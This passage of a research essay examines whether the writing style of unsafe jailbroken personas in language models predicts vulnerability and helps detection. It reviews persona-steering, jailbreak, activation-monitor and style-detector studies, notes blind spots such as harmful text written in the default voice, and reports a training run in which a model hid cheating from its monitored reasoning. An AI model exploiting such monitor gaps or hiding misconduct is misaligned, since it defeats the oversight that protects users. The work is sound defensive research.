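Lu and colleagues measured activations rather than text. The directions that distinguished roles accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variation in activations across ordinary assistant replies, and the researchers suggest that the rest includes information about content and syntax. A model could therefore move far along the axis while using "the" and "of" at about the same rates.

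The best sign of a connection with style is that strong steering made Llama and Gemma produce theatrical prose. Qwen more often answered as an invented human with a birthplace and years of experience. Under milder steering, it answered as a software developer called Alex Carter in fairly ordinary sentences. At least in that example, the identity changed before the style obviously did, though detecting a subtler change in style would require a word count.

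Steering also provides some evidence of cause and effect. Pushing the models towards the assistant made harmful answers less common. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Pushing the models away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, perhaps partly because the rate was already high.

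The researchers also tried activation capping, which changes an activation x only when its projection falls below a chosen threshold τ:

x′ = x − v × min(x · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, rescaled to a length of 1. If the projection is 3 and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 5 or more, nothing changes. Applying this capping to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

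In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker who traded in inside information. With capping, Qwen still took on the role but refused to help or suggested ethical alternatives. This makes capping useful for stylometry, because if capped and uncapped replies both sound like the broker but only the uncapped ones are harmful, the broker's voice can't be what makes them unsafe.

The same conversation is relevant to whether a model becomes safer when it returns to the assistant persona. Without capping, Qwen gave unethical information at first, but requests for ordinary explanations gradually moved its activations back towards the assistant persona. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users shared emotional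 problems or asked about the model's own nature.

The user's messages make such drift harder to interpret. The meaning of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's projection. An emotional message could both change a model's style and make a harmful answer more likely, without either effect causing the other.

### Unsafe personas that resemble the assistant

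*Persona Non Grata* describes a careful and cooperative persona that was often unsafe, which suggests that distance from the assistant is not the main danger. When prompts asked Llama 3.1 8B to be highly conscientious and agreeable, it gave unsafe answers only 3.8 percent of the time. Steering the model towards the same two traits raised the rate to 81.8 percent, the highest for any steered persona on that model. For a persona low in conscientiousness, the rate was lower with steering (29.5 percent) than with prompting (41.4 percent).

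A likely explanation for the result is that the direction for conscientiousness in this model's activations also pointed away from refusal. Steering towards careful behaviour would then weaken refusals as a side effect. Steering can also break a model's prose, but that doesn't seem to be the cause, because the unsafe answers the researchers inspected were coherent and well organised. Nor does the cause seem to be that steering imposes a stronger persona than a prompt does, because the gap remained when the researchers matched how strongly the persona appeared in replies to harmless prompts.

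The reversal also appeared in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at a higher steering strength. The conscientious, agreeable persona gave unsafe answers 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.8 percent for a neutral persona. The reversal did not appear in Gemma 3 27B, where unsafe rates under steering were 9.5 to 11.7 percent across all the personas, or in Qwen3.5 27B, where they were 1.5 to 5.2 percent.

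In Lu and colleagues' trait analysis, "conscientious" and "methodical" were on the assistant's side, so this persona resembles the assistant at least in its description. The researchers didn't measure its writing style. If its unsafe answers were also written in something close to the default voice, they would be a clear counterexample to the idea that the most distant personas are the most dangerous.

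Prompted personas were more predictable. Their danger rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.96 across models from three developers. The persona descriptions may have affected every model's willingness to help in similar ways, or the same personas may have been furthest from the default voice in every model. Measuring the style of the replies would help distinguish these explanations.

Ordinary personas can also make a jailbreak less effective. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each jailbreak fixed and added a system prompt describing one of five personality traits. The table shows attack success rates in percent for three older Llama models under one of the attacks.

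| Model | No persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |

Every persona made Llama 2 7B less safe and Llama 3.1 8B safer. The second result would be hard to explain if leaving the default voice were dangerous in itself. Some of the contrast comes from the starting rates, since a rate of 2 percent can't fall much and a rate of 90 percent can't rise much. The researchers also prepared each attack on the model without a persona, so adding a persona may have made the attack less suited to the model.

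The meaning of a persona prompt mattered more than its exact wording. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each personality description and tested them on Llama 2 13B. The trait accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in attack success, and the traits ranked in the same order of danger as with the original prompts. But the average success rate was higher with the paraphrases for all five traits. For agreeableness, it rose from 6 to 18.4 percent. A study that uses only one prompt per persona could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of character.

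### Predicting vulnerability from a model's replies

Comparing models requires a much larger sample. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers. They used the 79 models with complete replies to test whether models that answer similarly are also similarly vulnerable.

They converted each reply into a vector with a general-purpose text embedding. For every pair of models, they then compared the vectors prompt by prompt:

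distance between models i and k = √[(1/m) × Σ ‖average reply of i − average reply of k‖²]

where m is the number of prompts, and the sum covers all of them. They used these distances to place the models on an eight-dimensional map. To predict a model's attack success rate, they looked at the rates of its five nearest neighbours.

A map based on replies to 50 prompts scored 0.87 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25. Combining the map with the success rate on the same 50 prompts raised the score to 0.94. Maps based only on harmless prompts also predicted vulnerability better than assuming every model was average, and did about as well as maps based on the middling harmful categories. The researchers conclude that the map reflects a model's general behaviour more than its weakness on particular topics.

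This is the best evidence that a model's ordinary replies contain information about its vulnerability, but that information may not come from style. A general-purpose embedding represents what a reply says as well as how it says it, so the embeddings of replies from a model that helps and one that declines will be far apart even if both are equally polite.

In a later part of the study, models complied with only 73 percent of 100 harmless prompts, according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases. The harmless map may therefore partly reflect how readily each model refuses. The same kind of judge counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase and wasn't extremely short, so part of the prediction could come from measuring refusal twice. A judge model that assessed the answers gave similar rankings of vulnerability, but that doesn't remove refusals from the map.

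Helm and colleagues also compared replies between models, rather than comparing one model's default replies with its unsafe ones. Two vulnerable models might be close together on the map because they had similar post-training, even if neither had a distinctive unsafe persona. To test how much style contributes, a researcher could remove refusals, mask the content words and replace the text embedding with function-word rates. If the map still predicted attack success, a model's default voice alone would help predict its vulnerability. Measuring how distinct the unsafe persona's style is would then be useful only if it improved that prediction.

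The researchers repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts. The model's attack success rate ranged from 22.1 to 79.6 percent, and prompts that led to similar replies had similar rates. A model's vulnerability therefore depends heavily on its system prompt, which is a reason to use the same one for all models in a comparison.

### The style of harmful requests

*When Style Breaks Safety* studies the style of requests, not answers. It compares 2,134 harmful requests with and without phrases such as "create a list of". Attacks succeeded more often with the phrase in 32 of the 36 models. Removing the phrase can leave a bare topic that doesn't ask for anything, which might explain part of the difference, but the effect persisted in a separate test with artificial style phrases.

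Adding a style phrase tended to increase vulnerability more in models that attended more to the phrase than to the harmful subject, with a rank correlation of 0.456. The increase had no significant correlation with a model's size or release date. This comparison explains differences in how much a style phrase adds to vulnerability, not in how vulnerable the models are overall.

In one fine-tuning experiment, researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for either lists or poems. A copy trained on lists became much more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists, and a copy trained on poems became more likely to comply with harmful requests for poems. Lists, unlike poems, are common in many models' default voices. A model's vulnerability may therefore depend more on whether it has practiced a style without safety training in that style than on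 how far the style is from its default voice.

Adding a few refusals to harmful requests in the same style largely prevented the problem. Training a model to refuse while playing villains might similarly make it safer without making its villains sound less distinctive. If so, developers' choices of training data could weaken or remove any link between distinctness and vulnerability.

### Common causes and circular measurements

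A strong correlation between distinctness and attack success could still come from something that affects both. The most obvious candidate is role-play compliance, meaning how fully a model follows an instruction to play a character. A highly compliant model would write a more distinct unsafe persona and also be more vulnerable to role-play jailbreaks. Its harmless personas, such as a librarian or a pirate, would be unusually distinct too.

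Capability is another possible cause. A stronger model may write a more convincing villain, and it may also be better at recognising a disguised harmful request or at answering one. *Safetywashing* (2024) therefore calculated the correlation across models between each safety benchmark and a general capability score, to see which benchmarks mostly reflected ability. Later studies also compare safety scores with general ability. The direction of the relationship can vary. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge did better on customer-service tasks but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

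The choice of texts can also create a correlation. If a researcher samples the unsafe persona only from successful jailbreaks, a well-defended model will yield few texts, and small samples inflate Burrows' Delta. The safest models would then seem to have the most distinct personas. Including refusals would create a similar bias if the default-voice texts were all helpful answers, since the safest models would have the most refusals. A safety judge that reacts to sinister language would push the correlation in the opposite direction.

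Activation studies can have a related problem. Park and colleagues trained a classifier to separate successful from failed attacks, using activations recorded just before each reply. Across six conditions (five personas and no persona), the activations' average position along the classifier's direction correlated at 0.94 with the attack success rate. But the researchers had trained the classifier on the outcomes of those same attacks. For a new set of role prompts, the correlation was 0.61, which is a better guide to how well the direction would predict new results.

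The best protection is to keep the two measurements separate. Researchers can measure stylistic distinctness on answers to harmless questions, using the earlier controls for topic, length and refusals, and measure attack success on different, harmful requests. They should not use the texts from one measurement to choose words or settings for the other.

### A regression to test the link across models

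The missing test would compare many models by regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others fixed. For each model, the equation would be

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × distinctness + b₂ × capability + b₃ × role-play compliance + family effect

where p is the model's attack success rate. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps predicted rates between 0 and 1. Rescaling the three predictors to have a standard deviation of 1 makes their coefficients easier to compare. If b₁ were 0.3, a model with a persona one standard deviation more distinct would have odds of a successful attack 1.35 times as high. For a model with a 20 percent success rate, that would mean a rise to about 25 percent.

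The measurements would work as follows:

- **Distinctness:** Give every model the same unsafe-persona prompts and harmless questions. Measure how much further the answers are from default-voice answers than answers in the same voice are from each other, using one word list and one reference corpus for all models.
- **Capability:** Combine scores on several general tests, run under the same conditions for every model.
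- **Role-play compliance:** Ask for harmless characters, such as a pirate or a librarian, and measure how often the model fully adopts the role. A judge could use categories like those of Lu and colleagues.
- **Family effect:** Allow each group of related models to have a higher or lower average rate, because models that share a developer, a base model or training data are likely to share weaknesses.

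The researcher should run the regression both with and without a control for role-play compliance. If adopting other characters easily makes a model unsafe, controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study. Without the control, b₁ shows whether distinctness is a useful warning sign, while adding the control shows whether distinctness still predicts vulnerability after accounting for a general talent for playing roles. A positive result that disappeared with the control would favour role-play compliance as the explanation.

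Running the regression separately for each type of jailbreak would also help test whether a new character escapes the assistant's habits. If it does, the link between persona distinctness and vulnerability should be stronger for jailbreaks that assign a character than for those that only reword a request. An equally strong link for both would suggest a more general weakness. The attacks should succeed at moderate rates, because models that nearly always comply or nearly always refuse provide little information about what affects their safety.

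A sample of 10 or 20 models would be too small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but it became 0.02 when they expanded the comparison to 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) illustrates a similar problem with 14 models. An activation-based measure had a correlation of −0.55 with harmful compliance, just strong enough to be statistically significant, but the rank correlation was −0.42 and not significant. Three models weakened the trend by complying with nearly everything despite scoring high on the measure.

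For a simple correlation r, the approximate number of independent models needed is

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]²

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The two constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 takes about 47 models. A correlation of 0.3 takes about 85, and one of 0.5 takes about 29. Each additional control variable raises the requirement slightly.

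Related models count for less than independent ones. A rough adjustment is

effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1) × c₁ × c₂]

where k is the average number of models per family, and c₁ and c₂ are the correlations between members of a family in distinctness and attack success. Helm and colleagues' collection has about 3.4 models per provider. If both correlations were 0.7, its 82 models would be worth only about 38 independent ones, and a similar collection would need just over 100 models to be worth 47. Adding models from new developers would therefore help more than adding further versions of familiar ones.

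To compare personas within models, researchers could give every model the same 20 or more characters, then subtract each model's average distance and average attack success rate from its results for each character. This removes overall differences between models. The characters should include pairs like the angel and the demon, which differ in morality but may be equally distinct in style.

Conversations need a different design because the user's messages influence both the style of the model's replies and how harmful they are. Researchers could stop many conversations at different points, make several copies of each, and ask each copy a different harmful question from the same set. They would then test whether the style of the model's earlier replies predicts harmful answers among conversations with similar user messages. They would have to measure style only in those earlier replies, because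 including the harmful answer would mix the predictor with the outcome.

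## Whether a distinct style makes unsafe output easier to detect

A style measure can separate two large collections of text and still be poor at detecting unsafe output. A detector has to classify one reply or conversation at a time. Nearly all of these are harmless, and every false alert interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time.

### How a style detector would work

A simple detector compares a model's new text with a stored profile of its default voice.

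1. Collect several thousand default-voice replies to the kinds of request the model usually gets. Record the mean rate and standard deviation of each function word. These figures form the default profile.
2. Measure how far each new reply, or all the replies in a conversation so far, lies from the profile.
3. Correct for length, since short texts look far from any profile: score = (distance of the text − average distance of default-voice texts of that length) / standard deviation of those distances.
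4. Choose a threshold with a fresh set of default-voice texts. To flag 1 percent of them, set it at the score that 99 percent fall below.
5. Send an alert when a score passes the threshold. The provider might then stop the reply, or pass it to a slower and more accurate check.

This detector needs no examples of the unsafe persona. A provider that has examples could instead use a likelihood ratio between the two voices, but that would work best on personas similar to the examples.

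*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a working detector that uses changes in style to find instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. It therefore examines what a model reads rather than what it writes. The detector divides the document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens, computes nine features for each window, such as function-word rate, sentence length and the share of capital letters, and compares neighbouring windows. It raises an alert if the largest difference passes a threshold. It ignores texts of under 100 tokens because the features are too unstable at that length.

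On 80 documents that Munirathinam built from templates, adding this detector to a set of pattern-matching rules raised the F1 score from 0.889 to 1. On 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded hidden instructions, the style detector alone caught none of them. In the first set, the detector had responded to commands in capital letters. A detector tuned on unsafe personas with a theatrical style could, for the same reason, miss one that writes in a less conspicuous style.

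### A word-frequency detector for jailbroken replies

The closest evidence on unsafe replies comes from Luo and Gowda's vocabulary classifier. Its AUC fell from 0.95 on a related Qwen model to 0.52 on Gemma. A version trained on distilgpt2, an old model with weak safeguards, reached 0.82 on Gemma.

The Gemma results are fragile because Luo and Gowda had only four harmful outputs from that model. Each output accounts for a quarter of the AUC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.25. Changes in the ranking of two outputs could produce the whole gap between 0.82 and 0.52.

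AUC also doesn't show how many alerts would be wrong. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe replies that the detector flags. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the detector's average precision across all levels of recall. For a random ranking, this area is about equal to the share of unsafe replies in the data.

On distilgpt2, the classifier had an AUC of 0.70 but a precision-recall area of only 0.18. Its precision was high for the few replies it ranked highest but fell quickly after that. On Gemma, the AUC was 0.67 and the precision-recall area was 0.051, in data where about 2 percent of cases were harmful. The classifier did better than guessing, but most of its alerts would have been false.

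About a third of the 50 words and phrases that counted most towards the classifier's unsafe verdicts were typical of instructions. Yet only 3 of distilgpt2's 16 harmful outputs and 1 of Gemma's 4 contained any of four common instructional phrases, such as "start by" or "here are". The classifier missed harmful replies written as stories or descriptions, so it might well miss a villain's monologue too.

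The labels may also be biased towards marking instructions as harmful, because one of the two automatic judges that produced them checked for harmful or instruction-like content. If so, a classifier trained on them would learn the same bias.

Luo and Gowda also found more harm when they sampled several answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if any answer was harmful. Most of the increase occurred between one and about three answers. For example, if each answer independently had a 2 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of three answers would be harmful for 5.9 percent of prompts. Repeated sampling suits testing before release better than live monitoring, where the user normally sees one reply. It also increases false alarms. With three answers per prompt, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of answers would wrongly flag about 3 percent of prompts.

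### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is unsafe, and that a style detector has 90 percent recall and flags 1 percent of harmless replies. If p is the share of replies that are unsafe, then

precision = (p × recall) / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

which gives about 8 percent. Now suppose that 5 percent of all traffic is harmless role-play, and that the detector flags half of it because pirates and vampires don't sound like assistants either. Precision falls to about 2.5 percent.

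| Per million replies | No role-play | 5% harmless role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe replies flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Ordinary harmless replies flagged | 9,990 | 9,490 |
| Harmless role-play replies flagged | 0 | 25,000 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 2.5% |

Without role-play, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.09 percent before half the alerts were correct.

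A more distinct unsafe persona would help little. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 unsafe replies and flagged no ordinary ones would have a precision of only 3.8 percent if it still flagged half the role-play. For live detection, the unsafe persona's distance from the default voice therefore matters less than its distance from harmless characters. A detector trained to distinguish villains from other characters, such as pirates, might do better, although many harmless stories also contain villains.

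### Waiting for more text or acting early

Delta usually needs thousands of words, far more than a single reply contains. Suppose that an unsafe persona raises the average score of a reply by one standard deviation, and that replies vary independently. Averaging the scores of n replies reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With a threshold that flags 1 percent of default-voice text,

recall = Φ(√n − 2.33)

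where Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

| Replies in the unsafe persona | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 16 | 95% |

By the sixteenth reply, the user may already have everything they asked for, and some dangerous requests need only one answer. Frontier models can often recognise a developer's default voice from one short text, but they may not recognise an unsafe persona they have never seen.

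Averaging over a whole conversation also makes a late switch to the unsafe persona harder to detect. If the model writes 12 replies in its default voice and then four in the unsafe persona, averaging all 16 gives a recall of 9 percent, no better than scoring a single unsafe reply. Averaging only the last four would give 37 percent.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used activation monitors, which are small classifiers applied to a model's activations as it processes text, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On very long prompts, a monitor that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the harmful requests, while one that used the highest-scoring window of ten tokens missed 3 percent. Using the highest-scoring window could also work for style, though the windows would have to be much longer.

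Checking many windows of a conversation gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a conversation with 50 checks has about a 40 percent chance of at least one. The provider should therefore set the threshold by the share of whole conversations the detector flags, although the detector will then catch fewer unsafe replies.

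### Harmless text in an unusual voice

Role-play is the obvious source of false alerts, but ordinary work can also change a model's voice. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied long sessions in which models wrote and ran code for a user. They copied a real session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. After the filler, one model said it had no preferences, but after the coding session it chose Python.

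A judge model rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. The coding session lowered the average rating by at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. In one model that the researchers examined closely, counts of six features, including hedging phrases, dashes and paragraph breaks, showed the same broad shift, so how the judge rates answers can't fully explain the drop. However, the questions were about the model itself, and such questions tend to bring out an assistant's stock disclaimers, so a model's prose about code may change less.

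Emotional and philosophical conversations will probably also cause false alerts, since Lu and colleagues found that such conversations moved models' activations away from the assistant persona without any jailbreak.

A provider could reduce these errors by storing separate profiles for new chats, long coding sessions and role-play. But each profile widens the range of writing that counts as normal, which makes an unsafe persona easier to miss. The role-play profile would be especially broad.

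A detector that relies on vocabulary can also flag harmless text that shares words with harmful text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which covers the detection of malicious instructions in prompts, tested a word-frequency classifier much like Luo and Gowda's. The classifier assigned an 85 percent probability of an attack to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks. Terms for overriding instructions, such as "disregard" and "guidelines", appeared in 22.7 percent of 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. Similarly, a detector that had learned a villain's favourite words might flag a literature essay that quotes them.

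### Harmful text in the default voice

If unsafe replies have the same style as the model's ordinary replies, a detector that relies on style cannot tell them apart at any threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe replies, but it flags harmless ones at the same rate.

The share of unsafe replies written in the default voice limits a style detector's recall. If 40 percent of unsafe replies are in the default voice, even a detector that recognises all the others has a recall of about 60 percent. That share probably varies widely with the cause of the unsafe replies. It could be low for jailbreaks that ask for a theatrical character, and high for jailbreaks that reword a request or for a model fine-tuned on subtly bad advice. A researcher could estimate it by gathering unsafe replies from many kinds of jailbreak and counting how many score below the detector's threshold. The people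 or models judging which replies are unsafe should ignore style, or the sample will contain too many replies in a villainous voice.

This failure is more likely with models that act as agents, because much of their output is commands and terse working notes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a user asks an agent to destroy billing records and presents the job as routine. The paper's activation monitor flagged the request, the agent's reasoning and its command, while Kimi K3, which read the text, flagged none of them. A style detector would have had little prose to examine, and the agent's businesslike notes don't sound like a villain's.

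### How content classifiers and activation monitors compare

A content classifier, often a general language model with instructions describing the forbidden material, classifies text by its content. An activation monitor can use information that never appears in the text, but running one requires access to the model's internals. For example, the "toxic persona" feature could reveal a change in a model whose prose still sounded ordinary.

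Alfano and colleagues compared these two approaches to detecting cyber misuse of Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They trained their monitor on about a million labelled passages from conversations, most of them with agents, and tested it against three language models that read the text. This table shows the results for Kimi K3, with thresholds that flagged at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a separate dataset.

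| Test | Activation monitor | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The activation monitor was clearly better at finding harm within long sessions. For single requests, all three language models did better than the monitor when false alarms had to be rare. The comparison on coding sessions is less direct, because Kimi K3 gave one score to each session, or to each part of a very long one, while the monitor scored every token. A language model also produced the labels, although with a much more elaborate procedure than the classifiers used.

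An activation monitor can also catch attacks earlier than a style detector can. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the monitor reduced the rate of successful attacks that would have gone unnoticed from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. It caught most of them before the answer began, when a style detector would have had no reply text to analyze.

These tests cover only cyber misuse, and no comparable figures seem to exist for a style detector. Still, a style score would have to perform very well to compete on its own. That it needs little compute is only a small advantage, because the monitor, running on a separate chip, slowed Beam's output by only 0.6 percent with 64 users at once.

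A high AUC doesn't show that any of these monitors is useful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may have learned some difference between the two sets of examples other than malicious content, much as a style detector could learn the difference between prose and lists.

Content classifiers and activation monitors also raise false alarms, which tend to come from subject matter. Kramár and colleagues' chosen monitor flagged 0.7 percent of short, ordinary requests but 6.7 percent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that read the text, flagged 0.3 percent of the first group and 14.1 percent of the second. A question about how a famous data breach happened could trigger a false alarm in these systems, but the reply would probably be in the default voice. A style detector would more likely flag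 a harmless reply in an unusual voice, such as a bread recipe written in the style of a pirate. Because the errors differ, the two kinds of score might work better together.

Providers already combine monitors in stages. In Kramár and colleagues' best arrangement, a low-compute activation monitor classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8 percent of requests, to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the monitor or the language model alone. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also starts with a simple activation monitor, and its second stage combines a monitor with a separate classifier.

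A style score could take only part of the first stage's job. It could send an unusual reply for closer inspection, but it could not clear an ordinary-sounding one, because harmful text may be in the default voice. The fairest test would be to add the style score to an existing content classifier:

ln(odds that a reply is unsafe) = a + b₁ × content score + b₂ × style score

A researcher would fit this equation with and without the style score, set both versions to the same false-alarm rate on new data, and compare their recall. The new data should include plenty of harmless role-play, because otherwise the style score will look more useful than it is.

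### Where a style score could add information

A sudden change in style within a conversation is more informative than an unusual style alone. Comparing a reply with the model's earlier replies to the same user removes some effects of the system prompt, the subject and any role the user assigned at the start. For example, a model that has played a vampire in the same voice for 20 replies would not trigger an alert.

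One way to detect a change is a cumulative sum, a method that epidemiologists use to spot outbreaks. After each reply, the detector updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

The score measures how far the reply differs from the earlier ones, and the allowance is a small amount subtracted from each score to offset ordinary variation. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, scores of 0.2, −0.3, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9 give totals of 0, 0, 1.3, 2.9 and 4.3. The detector raises an alert on the third reply after the change, although no single score was extreme.

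Language models may be able to find such changes in less text. Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Claude*, tested four models on documents by several human authors and found the models sensitive to style changes between individual sentences. But in a chat, the user often causes the change by asking for a poem or a joke, so the detector should also check whether the latest request explains the new voice.

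Audits of fine-tuned models avoid several problems with live monitoring. The auditor tests whether a model has changed, rather than whether a single reply is unsafe, so the rarity of unsafe replies matters much less. The auditor can also collect as much text as necessary, ask the original and fine-tuned models exactly the same questions, and sample several answers to each.

A change in style is of limited use as a warning by itself, because harmless fine-tuning changes style too. For example, a model trained on a company's customer-service messages should sound like customer service. A more useful warning would be a style change on subjects far from the training data that is larger than the change in a matched control. Even that would be a reason to run more safety tests, not evidence of harm. Researchers could test whether this warning is useful by fine-tuning models on mixtures with increasing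 shares of bad advice and checking whether the style changes before the usual behavioural tests detect a problem.

People who can see only a model's text, such as outside researchers and customers, can also examine its style. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for this situation that detected what the paper calls persona drift in coding agents with an AUC of 0.83. The monitor compares the meaning of the user's prompts with descriptions of good and bad working habits, and does not examine the style of the model's replies. When Wang rewrote the descriptions from abstract maxims into first-person sentences about concrete tasks, the AUC on a set of invented prompts rose from 0.51 to 0.79. Wang attributes most of this increase to grammatical form, which suggests that a score meant to measure content can also depend on style.

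A style score could become useless if developers trained models to avoid triggering it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a similar case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Penalising an unsafe persona's style could likewise make the style rarer while more unsafe output goes undetected, so developers who use a style detector should keep its scores out of training.
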